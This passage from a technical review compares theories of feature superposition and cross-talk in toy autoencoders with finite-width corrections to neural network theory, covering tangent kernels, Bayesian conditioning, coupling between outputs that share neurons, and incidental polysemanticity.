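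The same numerical calculation gives a loss per feature of about 0.0035 at a width of 350 and 0.0011 at a width of 1,000, where the simplified formula gives 0.0009. Representing a feature at a width of 1,000 therefore produces about a sixth of the loss from dropping it. Accuracy is still limited, because the best network at this width multiplies its readout by about 1.5 and subtracts about 0.9, which erases most features with strengths below 0.6. Even with this subtraction, more than 50 inactive features produce a non-zero output on a typical input.

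These errors help explain how the critical width, below which a network stops representing every feature, relates to the decoding guarantees of the previous section. Compressed sensing also requires a width of order k log(F/k). Guo and colleagues point out that the critical width also grows in the same way as the width below which, in the work of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a single thresholding step fails to decode a fixed set of directions. The actual widths differ, however. At a width of 1,000, the guarantee for random sets covers an average of three or four active features, while the trained autoencoder represents all 10,000 features with 50 active. The guarantee requires the decoder to identify every active feature correctly, whereas training only minimises the mean squared error, which allows many small mistakes.

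The loss is a poor indicator of whether a network has dropped features. When Guo and colleagues forced all the directions to have equal length, so the network could not drop any, the curve of loss against width kept the same trend and a similar bend. A theory could therefore predict the loss fairly well but be wrong about which features the network represents.

### Where the Gaussian theory fails

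Above the critical width, the predicted loss is slightly too high. To find out why, Guo and colleagues measured the overlaps in the networks with equal lengths. The mean squared overlap had reached its theoretical minimum, so the variance of the cross-talk was as predicted, but its distribution was lopsided, with a lighter tail on the positive side. Only positive noise gets through the ReLU, so training had lowered the loss by changing the shape of the noise once its variance could fall no further. The triangle, in which every overlap is negative, is an extreme case of the same effect. When Guo and colleagues replaced the Gaussian in the formula with the measured distribution, the calculated loss matched the trained loss.

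The asymmetry depends mainly on m/F and vanishes as this ratio goes to zero. The error is therefore a finite-size effect, but it does not shrink as 1/m the way some finite-width corrections do. Widening the layer at fixed F makes the Gaussian approximation worse. Guo and colleagues also increased F while holding k/F and m/F fixed, and extrapolated the losses to infinite F. When they then reduced k/F, the extrapolated losses approached the predicted limit.

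A more serious failure concerns the spread of feature strengths. For strengths with mean 1 and variance s², the simplified critical width is

m* ≈ (4s²/(1 + s²)) k ln(F/k)

The critical width predicted by the simplified formula rises with the spread in feature strengths and is zero when all active features have the same strength. But in trained networks with k = 16, the critical width fell as the spread grew. Minimising the Gaussian loss numerically gives the right trend, so the error again comes from the simplification. The factor k ln(F/k) is therefore more reliable than its coefficient.

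Unequal frequencies cause a different problem. Guo and colleagues made the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to 1/i^α. Their theory correctly predicts that the critical width rises with α, because the rarest features are the last to be worth representing. It also predicts that, well above the critical width, the loss does not depend on α, but in trained networks the loss fell as α rose. In the theory, every represented feature gets the same amount of space, but trained networks give more to frequent features.

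The leverage score from the previous section measures this space. Elhage and colleagues had used a different measure, equivalent to capacity, and Guo and colleagues credit Ivanov and colleagues' *Spectral Superposition* (2026) with the result that a feature's capacity never exceeds its leverage score. For unit directions the proof is short. Let S = WWᵀ, so that W_iᵀSW_i is the sum of the squared overlaps of feature i with all features, including itself. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

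1 = (W_i·W_i)² ≤ (W_iᵀSW_i)(W_iᵀS⁻¹W_i)

Dividing both sides by the first factor on the right leaves the capacity on the left and the leverage score on the right. The two are equal exactly when W_i is an eigenvector of S, which is why the spectrum of S matters. Guo and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 features of unequal frequency and 1,000 dimensions, and found that each feature's squared overlaps were almost exactly what equality implies. The leverage score therefore predicts how much cross-talk each feature receives, even when the features share the space unequally.

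Predicting the leverage scores themselves is harder. Guo and colleagues expanded the loss around equal frequencies. The expansion correctly predicts that a more frequent feature gets more space, a shorter direction and a less negative bias, but it overestimates these changes. It assumes small differences in frequency, but even at α = 0.2 the most frequent of 10,000 features is about five times as frequent as the average. Above α of about 1, features no longer divide into represented and dropped ones, because the lengths of their directions vary continuously.

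### Exponents, correlations and absolute errors

An exponent is the slope of the loss against width on a log-log plot. Multiplying every loss by ten leaves this slope unchanged, so comparing exponents tests only how the loss scales with width, not how large it is. The fitted exponent can also depend on the range of widths used.

In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01, noticeably above 1. They used 1,024 features with frequencies proportional to 1/i^1.1 and widths from 32 to 512. They kept the random feature directions fixed and trained the biases and a square matrix between the encoder and the decoder. They describe the result as consistent with the findings of Liu and colleagues.

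Much of the difference from 1 follows from geometry. The trained matrix can take the form of a multiple of (WWᵀ)⁻¹, which compensates for the unevenness of random directions. The ratio of cross-talk variance to squared signal is then close to its minimum, which is proportional to (F−m)/(m(F−1)). This is not a pure power law, because it falls to zero at m = F. A straight line fitted to it at widths of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 has a slope of about 1.2, but over the range that Liu and colleagues used, the slope is only 1.04. The rest of the difference may come from the unequal frequencies, but nobody has tested this. The quoted uncertainty of 0.01 covers only the scatter around the fitted line, not the choice of widths. The studies led by Guo, Liu and Chen also share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

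A correlation shows whether predicted and measured values rise and fall together. Like an exponent, it is unaffected by a constant factor. If every prediction were 1.94 times the measured value, the correlation would be 1, but the average error would be 94 per cent.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, trained toy autoencoders with 10, 20 or 40 features, at four levels of sparsity and widths up to 10, with 20 random seeds for each setting. Their formula assumes that a layer keeps its m/(p ln(1/p)) most important features and loses the rest completely. This number equals the simplified r = F m/m* of Guo and colleagues. Across 140 data points, the predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.93, but the mean absolute percentage error was 93.9 per cent. The formula therefore ranks the networks well but predicts the size of their losses poorly.

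The paper's abstract instead gives a median accuracy above 93 per cent. Both figures can be right if a minority of the predictions are badly wrong, or if the two calculations use different points or definitions. Sarkar and Deka attribute the poor absolute fit to systematic overestimation. But they derive the formula as a lower bound, so a trained network that does better than the bound must violate one of its assumptions.

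The formula predicts a non-zero loss for exactly 140 of the design's 312 combinations of setting and width. This matches the number of data points in the comparison, which suggests that the comparison left out the other 172 combinations. The predicted loss is zero for those because the formula treats every feature as represented and has no term for cross-talk. Guo and colleagues attribute all of the loss at those widths to cross-talk.

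## What do expansions in 1/width calculate?

Expansions in 1/width start from a fixed input and a network with random weights, whereas the theories in the last two sections start from sparse features in a layer too narrow for them. The expansions calculate how the network's output, tangent kernel and training would vary if we drew the weights again. They take the form of an infinite-width result plus terms in 1/m.

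### One hidden layer

A small case shows where the first correction comes from. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one output and an input x of length 1:

f(x) = √(2/m) Σ_i a_i φ(w_i·x)

All the weights are independent standard Gaussians. The factor of 2 compensates for the half of the signal that the ReLU discards, so the output variance is exactly 1 at every width.

Suppose we fix the hidden weights w_i and redraw only the output weights a_i. The output is then a weighted sum of Gaussians, which is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and variance

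q = (2/m) Σ_i φ(w_i·x)²

This variance depends on the hidden weights, so it is random too. Each term 2φ(w_i·x)² has mean 1 and mean square 6, so its variance is 5. q averages m independent terms of this kind, so it has mean 1 and variance 5/m.

A Gaussian with variance q has a fourth moment of 3q². The fourth cumulant, which is zero for a Gaussian, is therefore

κ₄ = E[f⁴] − 3E[f²]² = 3(E[q²] − E[q]²) = 3 × 5/m = 15/m

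At a width of 100, κ₄ is 0.15. The output has unit variance, so κ₄ is also its excess kurtosis, and we can compare it with that of cross-talk in a bottleneck. Changes in variance also made the tails of the cross-talk heavier, giving an excess kurtosis of about 0.048 with 50 active features. A random ReLU network reaches the same value at a width of about 310, but its variance differs between sets of weights, whereas the bottleneck's differed between inputs.

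To first order in 1/m, the density of the output is the Gaussian density multiplied by

1 + (κ₄/24)(f⁴ − 6f² + 3)

At a width of 100, this correction raises the density at zero by 2 per cent and doubles it at four standard deviations. At that distance, the correction is as large as the term it corrects, so the first-order formula is much more reliable near the centre of the distribution than in the tails.

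Cumulants above the fourth shrink faster as m grows. The sixth cumulant of the output is 15 times the third cumulant of q, and the third cumulant of an average of m independent terms falls as 1/m². For this network, the sixth cumulant is 660/m². In *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, Yaida (2019) proved that for networks of any fixed depth, the fourth cumulant is of order 1/m and all higher ones are of order 1/m² or smaller. A theory to first order in 1/m therefore needs only the variance and the fourth cumulant. Yaida holds the number of outputs fixed as m grows, which matters for networks with many outputs.

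### Depth

With more layers, the inputs to a neuron are no longer exactly Gaussian, because their variance depends on the random activations of the layer below. Yaida handles this one layer at a time. The first layer's sums w_i·x are exactly Gaussian at any width. Averaging over them gives the statistics of the first layer's activations, averaging over the next set of weights gives the statistics of the next layer's sums, and so on up to the output.

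For a single input, the calculation reduces to a short recursion. Let U_ℓ/m be the variance of q at layer ℓ, and let C/m be the variance of each weight. Then, to leading order,

U_{ℓ+1} = χ²U_ℓ + C²(⟨φ⁴⟩ − ⟨φ²⟩²)

The angle brackets are averages over the Gaussian of the infinite-width theory. The first term is randomness from earlier layers, and χ is the factor by which a layer multiplies a small change in variance. The last term is new randomness from having only m neurons in the layer. Disturbances grow exponentially with depth if χ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Roberts and Yaida call χ = 1 criticality. For ReLU, it requires C = 2, the value used above.

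At criticality each ReLU layer adds 5 to U, so after L hidden layers the output has a fourth cumulant of about 15L/m. The correction grows with depth, and Roberts and Yaida conclude that the expansion parameter is L/m rather than 1/m alone.

We can check this for ReLU without an expansion, because multiplying a ReLU layer's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. For a single input, the random variance q at the output is therefore a product of L independent factors, one per layer, each with mean 1 and variance 5/m. So E[q²] = (1 + 5/m)^L, and the exact fourth cumulant is 3[(1 + 5/m)^L − 1].

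| Hidden layers, L | Width, m | L/m | First-order value, 15L/m | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.94 |

The two networks with L/m = 0.1 have almost the same fourth cumulant, although one is ten times as wide. When both L and m are large, (1 + 5/m)^L approaches exp(5L/m), and expanding this exponential to first order in L/m gives the first-order result. Boris Hanin has since proved estimates of this kind for the output and its derivatives, for a broad class of activation functions.

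The coefficient depends on the activation function. Roberts and Yaida find that the relative variance of q grows as 5L/m for ReLU, 2L/m for a network with no nonlinearity and (2/3)L/m for tanh. In tanh networks, finite width also lowers the mean of q by a fraction of about L/(3m). Raising the variance of the weights by a fraction 2/(3m) removes the part of this reduction that grows with depth. ReLU networks don't need this adjustment because every factor in the product has a mean of exactly 1.

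Roberts and Yaida distinguish three regimes by the ratio of depth to width, L/m. When L/m is close to zero, the infinite-width theory is adequate. When it is small but not negligible, the first correction should be enough to describe the network. When it is large, networks differ so much from one initialisation to the next that no single description fits them. They expect most practical networks to fall in the middle regime, and they show that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, allow a larger ratio. But the book leaves out the numerical checks of its formulas, so evidence for these claims has to come from elsewhere.

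### The tangent kernel before training

For learned cross-talk, the finite-width behaviour of the NTK, Θ(x, x′), matters more than that of the output, because the NTK describes how training on one input changes the output on another. At finite width, the NTK varies between initialisations, and its average may also differ from the infinite-width value.

These two effects have different sizes. For the ReLU network with one hidden layer, differentiating with respect to all the weights gives

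Θ(x, x) = (2/m) Σ_i 1[w_i·x > 0] ((w_i·x)² + a_i²)

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average is 2 at every width. The standard deviation, relative to this average, is √(3/m), or 17 per cent at a width of 100 and 1.7 per cent at 10,000. The kernel of one particular network therefore differs from the infinite-width kernel by an amount of order 1/√m, even where the average does not differ at all. The series in 1/m describes averages, including the average squared deviation, and can't give the deviation in a given network.

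Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved how this spread grows with depth in ReLU networks. They write the output as a sum over all paths from the input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron along it is active. Moments of the kernel are then sums over groups of paths, and the corrections come from paths that meet at the same neuron. The result is

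E[Θ(x, x)²] / E[Θ(x, x)]² ≍ exp(5L/m)

The symbol ≍ means that the ratio lies between two constant multiples of the right-hand side. If depth and width grow together, the kernel stays random however large the network becomes. The theorem gives the rate of exponential growth but not the constant in front, so it cannot predict the spread at a particular width and depth. For one hidden layer, the calculation above gives the exact ratio, 1 + 3/m.

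### The kernel during training

The equation for training from the first section, df(x)/dt = Σ_j Θ(x, x_j)(y_j − f(x_j)), is exact at any width as long as Θ is the network's current kernel. To use it at finite width, we need to know how Θ changes. Applying the chain rule again gives

dΘ(x, x′)/dt = Σ_j Θ₃(x, x′, x_j) (y_j − f(x_j))

The new kernel Θ₃ depends on three inputs and contains second derivatives of the output. It also changes during training, at a rate set by a four-input kernel Θ₄, which changes at a rate set by Θ₅, and so on without end. Jiaoyang Huang and Horng-Tzer Yau wrote down this chain in 2019 and named it the neural tangent hierarchy.

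A network with no nonlinearity shows why the chain can stop early. Let f = (1/√m) Σ_i a_i (w_i·x), with one training example: an input x of length 1 and a target y. A short calculation gives

- Θ = (1/m) Σ_i (a_i² + (w_i·x)²), which averages 2 at initialisation
- Θ₃ = (4/m) f
- Θ₄ = (4/m) Θ
- Θ₅ = (16/m²) f

Θ₃ and Θ₄ are of order 1/m, and Θ₅ is of order 1/m². To compute only the first correction, we can treat Θ₄ as constant and drop the later terms. The same scaling holds in deep nonlinear networks. Roberts and Yaida show that the first correction needs derivatives of the output up to the third, and that higher derivatives contribute at order 1/m² or smaller. At this order the trained network also depends on the learning algorithm, whereas the infinite-width prediction does not.

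In the linear example we can solve the equations exactly, because Θ² − (4/m)f² stays constant throughout training. Once the output has reached the target,

Θ_end² = Θ_start² + (4/m)(y² − f_start²)

Suppose the width is 100, the kernel starts at 2, the output starts at 0 and the target is 2. Training raises the kernel by about 2 per cent, to 2.0396, and the first-order formula gives 2.04. The initial kernels of such networks have a relative standard deviation of 1/√m, or 10 per cent, so at this width random initialization typically moves the kernel further from its infinite-width value than training does.

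The exact solution also shows when truncation is justified. The kernel changes little if y²/m is small. A target of order √m changes the kernel by a finite fraction at any width, which agrees with Chizat and colleagues' finding that laziness depends on the scale of the output as well as on width. The training error also has to shrink fast enough, because the change in Θ accumulates while y − f is nonzero. Huang and Yau proved that a truncated hierarchy approximates the full training dynamics if the network is wide enough for its data.

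For deep ReLU networks, Hanin and Nica calculated the average first update of Θ(x, x) under squared error, with x as the only example in the batch. Relative to the kernel itself, the update has a size of order

(L²/(m n₀)) exp(5L/m)

where n₀ is the number of input coordinates. At fixed depth this falls as 1/m, but it grows at least as the square of the depth. They conjecture that networks with large depth and width and a small, non-zero L/m could be stable enough to train and still learn features from the data. They leave open whether larger batches, or the kernel between two different inputs, behave in the same way.

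ReLU complicates the counting because its second derivative is zero except at the kink, where it is undefined. During training, each neuron's input moves by about 1/√m, so roughly √m of the m neurons start with inputs close enough to zero to switch on or off. Each contributes about 1/m to the kernel. By this rough estimate, switching alone can change the kernel by order 1/√m, which is larger than the smooth correction. A derivative taken at initialisation does not capture these switches, because no neuron's input is exactly zero at that point.

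### Diagrams

The algebra becomes long beyond these simple cases. With several inputs, the first-order statistics of the outputs and the NTK at initialisation require two corrected averages and five further functions of four inputs each. The kernels that drive training require another six. Physicists organise similar sums with Feynman diagrams when they calculate how particles interact, and each diagram stands for one term. Ethan Dyer and Guy Gur-Ari applied the method to the NTK in 2019, using diagrams to find the power of 1/m at which each quantity first appears. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) gives rules that also produce the coefficients.

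In these diagrams, a solid line represents a neuron's input, and a pair of dotted lines represents a fluctuation of the NTK. The lines meet at vertices, which represent neurons in the layer below. Each diagram shows one way the quantities being averaged can depend on the same random neurons, and the rules assign it a power of 1/m and a Gaussian average.

The fourth cumulant needs two diagrams. In one, all four lines lead to a single neuron in the layer below. In the other, they lead to two different neurons, which are correlated through the layers further down. These diagrams correspond to the two terms in the recursion for U, the new randomness and the inherited randomness. The first correction to the average NTK needs five diagrams, and Guillen and colleagues believe that nobody had derived its full recursion before. The diagrams therefore count the ways a handful of outputs and gradients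 can share neurons. They do not count features, and their neurons have random weights, whereas training has coordinated the weights of the shared neurons in a trained circuit.

Guillen and colleagues use the rules to prove that the average of Θ(x, x) has no finite-width correction, at any order in 1/m, if the activation function is ReLU or any other function that scales with its input. This was already known for ReLU, for example from Hanin and Nica's formula for the average, which grows in proportion to depth and does not depend on width. The result covers only the average, and only when both arguments of the kernel are the same input. The kernel of a single network still fluctuates, by √(3/m) for one hidden layer.

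The average kernel between two different inputs has finite-width corrections once there is more than one hidden layer. A ReLU layer's kernel is proportional to the length of each activation vector but depends nonlinearly on the angle between the two. Random fluctuations that stretch both vectors by the same factor average out, while fluctuations in the angle or in the ratio of the lengths leave a correction of order 1/m. Interference between inputs during training depends on this part of the kernel, so it can't be calculated from the exact result for a single input.

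Guillen and colleagues tested their formulas against sampled networks. For GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, they solved the recursions numerically and compared the results with averages over 100,000 random networks for the NTK and a million for the covariance of the neurons' inputs. At the fourth layer, for two different inputs, the corrected prediction agreed closely with the averages at widths above about 20, where the infinite-width value was visibly off. They also sampled five million four-layer ReLU networks and found no correction to the average of Θ(x, x), while the average for two different inputs approached its infinite-width value only gradually as the layers widened.

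This is good evidence that the first-order formulas are right and that they remain useful in surprisingly narrow layers. But the sampled networks were untrained, and a formula that predicts their average well may be far off for any one of them. At a width of 20, for example, the standard deviation of the kernel in the ReLU network with one hidden layer is 39 per cent of its mean.

### Conditioning on data

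Bayesian inference is another way to bring in training data, and it avoids following gradient descent through time. It treats the distribution of the initial weights as a prior and conditions it on the training examples. At infinite width, conditioning leaves the statistics of the hidden layers unchanged, so the network learns no new representation. Roberts and Yaida find that the hidden layers do adapt at finite width.

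For one hidden layer and one output, the leading correction follows from the random variance at the start of this section. With several inputs, q becomes a matrix K̂, whose entry K̂_ab measures how similar the hidden layer's responses to inputs a and b are. Its average over the prior is K. Given K̂, the outputs on the training inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance K̂, so observing the targets y makes some values of K̂ more likely than others. Expanding in the small difference K̂ − K gives

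E[K̂_ab | y] ≈ K_ab + ½ Σ_{c,d} cov(K̂_ab, K̂_cd) [K⁻¹yyᵀK⁻¹ − K⁻¹]_{cd}

The covariances are taken under the prior and are of order 1/m. If K is close to the identity matrix, the term yyᵀ makes the hidden layer respond more similarly to two inputs whose targets have the same sign, and less similarly if the signs differ. With a single noiseless training example, a ReLU layer and K = 1, the right-hand side is 1 + 2.5(y² − 1)/m. For a target of 2 and a width of 100, the expected squared length of the hidden response rises by 7.5 per cent.

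Jacob Zavatone-Veth and colleagues showed in *Asymptotics of Representation Learning in Finite Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) that this form holds for a wide class of networks with a linear output layer. They worked out the correction explicitly for deep linear networks, both fully connected and convolutional, and for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. This result is the closest of these to feature learning, because the correction describes a representation adapting to its data. But the correction is a small change to a random hidden layer, whereas the triangle and pentagon arrangements of the toy autoencoder replace the initial directions entirely.

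### What the averages run over

All of these calculations fix the inputs and average over random weights. The Bayesian version also fixes the inputs, but its average favors weights that fit the targets better. The formulas for cross-talk in a bottleneck instead fix one set of feature directions and average over inputs in which different features are active. The finite-width formulas for these networks depend on the inputs only through their lengths and inner products, and they do not include the number of features F, the number active at once k or the probability p.

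Nothing prevents us from averaging over sparse inputs afterwards. Suppose that each feature has its own input coordinate, that exactly k features are active, and that their strengths are uniform between 0 and 2, as in the earlier example. The variance of the ReLU network's output is then proportional to the squared length of the input, which has a relative variance of 0.8/k. Averaging over both inputs and weights gives an output with

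excess kurtosis = 3[(1 + 0.8/k)(1 + 5/m) − 1] ≈ 2.4/k + 15/m

With 50 active features and a width of m = 1,000, the data contribute 0.048 and the finite width contributes 0.015. The expansion in 1/m calculates only the finite-width contribution. The data's contribution comes from their sparsity and would remain in an infinitely wide network.

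## Do finite-width corrections predict cross-talk between outputs that share neurons?

Cross-talk needs at least two outputs, while the calculations of the previous section mostly followed one. Suppose the same ReLU layer feeds T outputs, each with readout weights of its own:

f_t(x) = √(2/m) Σ_i a_ti φ(w_i·x), for t = 1, …, T

All the weights are again independent standard Gaussians, and x has length 1. Uncited results below are short, unpublished calculations for this network.

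### Outputs that share only their size

If we fix the hidden weights and redraw the readout weights, the outputs are independent Gaussians, because no two of them have a readout weight in common. But they all have the same variance q, the random quantity from the previous section. When q happens to be large, every output tends to be large. The average of f_s²f_t² is therefore the average of q², and

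cov(f_s², f_t²) = Var(q) = 5/m

The outputs themselves have zero covariance at every width, so the value of one never helps predict the sign of another. As m goes to infinity, q converges to 1 and the remaining dependence disappears.

Roberts and Yaida express the same effect as a conditional variance. For this network their formula gives

E[f_t² | f_s] ≈ 1 + (5/(2m))(f_s² − 1)

At a width of 100, an output of 2 raises the expected square of every other output from 1 to 1.075. This increase grows in proportion to depth. Roberts and Yaida compare the link between outputs to Donald Hebb's idea that nerve cells that are active together become associated. They argue that a finite-width network is predisposed to form associations before it has seen any data.

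### Learning about one output from another

In Bayesian inference with an infinitely wide network, the training targets for one output have no effect on the predictions for another, however many examples there are. Roberts and Yaida regard this as a defect because the correct value of one output can carry information about the others. For example, a handwritten 2 may look somewhat like a 7 or a 3.

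At finite width, outputs that share a hidden layer affect one another's predictions. The targets for output s make some hidden responses more likely than others, and output t depends on the same responses. In the leading correction that Roberts and Yaida derive, the effect of s on the prediction for t is proportional to t's data and quadratic in s's data. Reversing the sign of all of s's targets therefore leaves this effect unchanged, and if t's targets are all zero, its average prediction stays at zero regardless of s's targets.

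A case with one training input x₁ and one perpendicular test input shows how large the effect is. If output t has the target y_t at x₁, the infinite-width prediction at the test input is y_t/π. To first order, a second output with target y_s at x₁ changes this prediction by a fraction

−(y_s² − 1)/m

With y_s = 2 and a width of 100, the prediction shrinks by 3 per cent. An unusually large target makes it likely that the hidden layer responds strongly to x₁. The hidden-layer similarity between x₁ and the test input rises less than proportionally with that response, so output t generalises less from x₁ to the test input.

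These effects add up over outputs. Fifty other outputs with a target of 2 would shrink the prediction by 15 per cent at a width of 1,000. At a width of 100, the formula gives 150 per cent, which would reverse the prediction's sign. That is impossible because ReLU responses and the similarities between them are never negative. The correction is small only if T/m is small, so a large m alone is not enough.

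The number of outputs, T, also appears in the general formula of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, where the leading correction to the similarities in a hidden layer is proportional to T. They point out that the ordinary Gaussian-process limit fails if T/m, the ratio of outputs to width, does not go to zero. In deep linear networks that fit their training data without noise and have suitably scaled weights, the average similarity matrix at hidden layer ℓ moves a fraction Tℓ/m of the way from the similarities between inputs to the similarities between targets. With 50 outputs and a width of 1,000, it moves 5 per cent of the way in the first hidden layer and 10 per cent in the second.

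Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested the theory on linear networks with two hidden layers, using 5,000 images of handwritten digits. As predicted, the departure from the infinite-width similarities fell as 1/m and was twice as large in the second layer as in the first. This conflicts with a footnote in Roberts and Yaida's book, which puts the change in layers before the last hidden one at order 1/m². The linear experiments support order 1/m, so outputs also influence one another through the earlier layers they share.

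### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent couples outputs more directly. With T outputs, the tangent kernel at a pair of inputs is a T × T matrix. Its entry Θ_st is the inner product of the gradients of f_s and f_t, and it measures how correcting output t changes output s. In the infinite-width limit that Jacot and colleagues derived, this matrix is a single number times the identity, so correcting one output does not change the others.

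At finite width the readout weights still cause no coupling, since each belongs to one output. The hidden weights belong to all of them. Differentiating with respect to the hidden weights gives, for s ≠ t,

Θ_st(x, x) = (2/m) Σ_i a_si a_ti 1[w_i·x > 0]

The products a_si a_ti are as often positive as negative, so the mean is zero. About half of the m neurons are active, and each contributes a variance of 4/m², so the total variance is 2/m. Dyer and Gur-Ari's *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019) also finds a kernel variance of order 1/m, for deep linear networks. The diagonal entry Θ_ss has a mean of 2, half from the readout weights and half from the hidden weights.

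Now let every output have an error of the same size e at x, and suppose that the errors do not depend on the initial weights. Output s changes at the rate

df_s/dt = Θ_ss e_s + Σ_{t≠s} Θ_st e_t

The first term has a typical size of 2e. The terms in the sum are uncorrelated, each with variance 2e²/m, so their variances add up to 2(T−1)e²/m. The disturbance from the other outputs, relative to the output's own update, is therefore about

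√((T−1)/(2m))

At a width of 100, this is 0.07 for one other output and 0.5 for fifty. The diagonal entry also fluctuates by 17 per cent at this width, which is as much as six other outputs disturb an update. But a change in the diagonal entry only speeds up or slows down an output's progress towards its target, while the disturbance from other outputs can move it away from the target.

The formula describes the first training step from a random initialisation, not the error that remains after training. If the kernel stays fixed and the network trains all its outputs at x together, every error goes to zero despite the coupling, because the readout weights alone can correct each output. The coupling only makes the network learn some combinations of outputs faster than others. For fifty outputs at a width of 100, the Marchenko–Pastur law for the eigenvalues of random matrices implies that the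 network learns the fastest combination roughly five times as fast as the slowest.

Training the outputs one after another leaves a lasting error. If training corrects output t by e while output s is not being trained, s typically moves by e/√(2m), or 0.07e at a width of 100. The coupling also depends on the inputs, because the off-diagonal entry between inputs x and x′ contains a factor x·x′. In a network with one hidden layer, training one output on x therefore has no immediate effect on a different output at any input perpendicular to x.

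Training also adds a systematic part to the coupling. Suppose the outputs start at zero and the network learns targets y_s and y_t at a single input. Both sets of readout weights then shift along the same vector of hidden activations, which adds about y_s y_t/(2m) to Θ_st. If both targets are 2 and the width is 100, this term is 0.02, compared with a random part of about 0.14. The systematic part has a predictable sign, so it can accumulate over many outputs, while the random parts partly cancel.

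### Comparison with overlapping features

The disturbance resembles the cross-talk of a linear bottleneck, which is about √(k/m) when k features with random directions are active at strength 1.

| Width, m | One other output | Fifty other outputs | Fifty other active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Both formulas come from inner products of random vectors. For a given input, the gradient of output s with respect to the hidden weights depends on s only through the readout weights from the active neurons to s, which form a random vector with about m/2 coordinates. Two such vectors, scaled to unit length, have a mean squared overlap of 2/m instead of the bottleneck's 1/m, which makes the disturbance √2 times larger. However, the readout weights contribute half of the output's own update, which halves the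 relative disturbance. Together, these two effects produce the factor of 1/√2 between the formulas.

Both calculations assume that the vectors point in independent random directions, that the contributions have similar sizes, and that their signs are unrelated, so their variances add. If only k of the other outputs have errors on a given input, k replaces T − 1, just as only active features cause cross-talk in a bottleneck.

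Bottleneck cross-talk is an error in the value read out on each input, while the disturbance between outputs is an error in the direction of a training step. When F exceeds m, no choice of directions can remove bottleneck cross-talk for all features, because of the bound on squared overlaps. If the number of outputs is below about m/2, their readout vectors can be perpendicular on the neurons active at a given input, and the coupling between outputs at that input would then be zero.

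### Measured coupling in wide networks

Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022) proved in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* that, for deep ReLU networks at initialisation, the off-diagonal entries shrink relative to the diagonal ones at least as fast as 1/√m. They also computed the kernel for four architectures at several widths, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. In all four, the kernel came closer to diagonal as the width grew, in line with the theorem. They scaled the weights differently from the way described above, so the experiment supports the power of m but does not test the coefficient.

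Mohamadi and colleagues nevertheless describe the kernels of most practical networks as very far from diagonal. The two findings are compatible because the number of off-diagonal entries grows as T². In the one-layer network with ten outputs and a width of 100, a typical off-diagonal entry is less than a tenth the size of a diagonal one, but the absolute values of all 90 off-diagonal entries add up to about half the diagonal total.

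The theorem covers only untrained networks, and Mohamadi and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold after a few epochs of training. To test how much the coupling matters for prediction, they replaced the 10 × 10 matrix for each pair of images with a single number times the identity, which removes the coupling, and used the result to predict the classes of 500 test images. The simplified kernel was almost always more accurate than the full one. One would expect this if most of the coupling were noise, although the predictions came from a fixed kernel, not from the trained network itself.

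Outputs that share neurons become independent in some infinite-width limits but not others. Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2021), in *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning*, study ReLU networks that minimise the training loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. They say a model cannot benefit from multi-task learning if deleting the data for all other tasks never changes what it learns about the remaining one. This is true of networks in the Gaussian-process limit but not of the penalised networks, even when every hidden layer is infinitely wide.

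This happens because the penalty is smaller when outputs share neurons. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by a positive constant and dividing its output weights by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. The smallest penalty this rescaling can give is twice the product of the lengths of the neuron's input and output weight vectors. Suppose two outputs need the same neuron, each with an output weight of c, and the input weight vector has length 1. The penalty is then 4c for two separate neurons and 2√2 c, about 29 per cent less, for one shared neuron. For T outputs, the penalty grows as √T with a shared neuron and as T with separate neurons.

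This saving does not depend on m, so corrections to the Gaussian-process limit in powers of 1/m do not describe it. The theorem of Heiss and colleagues applies to networks that minimise the penalised loss exactly, which gradient descent may not find. It still shows that, at the same large width, a network's outputs can be almost independent or strongly coupled, depending on how the network was scaled and trained.

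### Features that collide by chance

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can come to represent several unrelated features even when the layer has enough neurons for every feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity, which Shi and colleagues distinguish from superposition. A toy autoencoder makes it possible to count the neurons that features share by accident.

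*Incidental polysemanticity*, the preliminary report of the work, describes a model with output ReLU(WᵀWx), no biases, and m at least F. Each of the F training inputs has a single feature active at strength 1. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute activations, which for these inputs equals the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty makes the individual neurons matter because rotating the hidden layer would change its value.

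Three forces act on each feature direction W_i. The reconstruction error pulls its length towards 1, interference pushes it away from directions with which it has a positive overlap, and the penalty shrinks every non-zero weight at the same rate. If we ignore interference, the magnitude of weight k in W_i changes in proportion to

(1 − |W_i|²)|W_ki| − λ

Weights above λ/(1 − |W_i|²) grow and the rest shrink. As weights reach zero, the length of W_i approaches 1 and the threshold rises, until only one neuron remains. The number of non-zero weights falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where t is the training time, and reaches one when t is about 1/λ. The remaining neuron is usually the one with the largest weight at initialisation.

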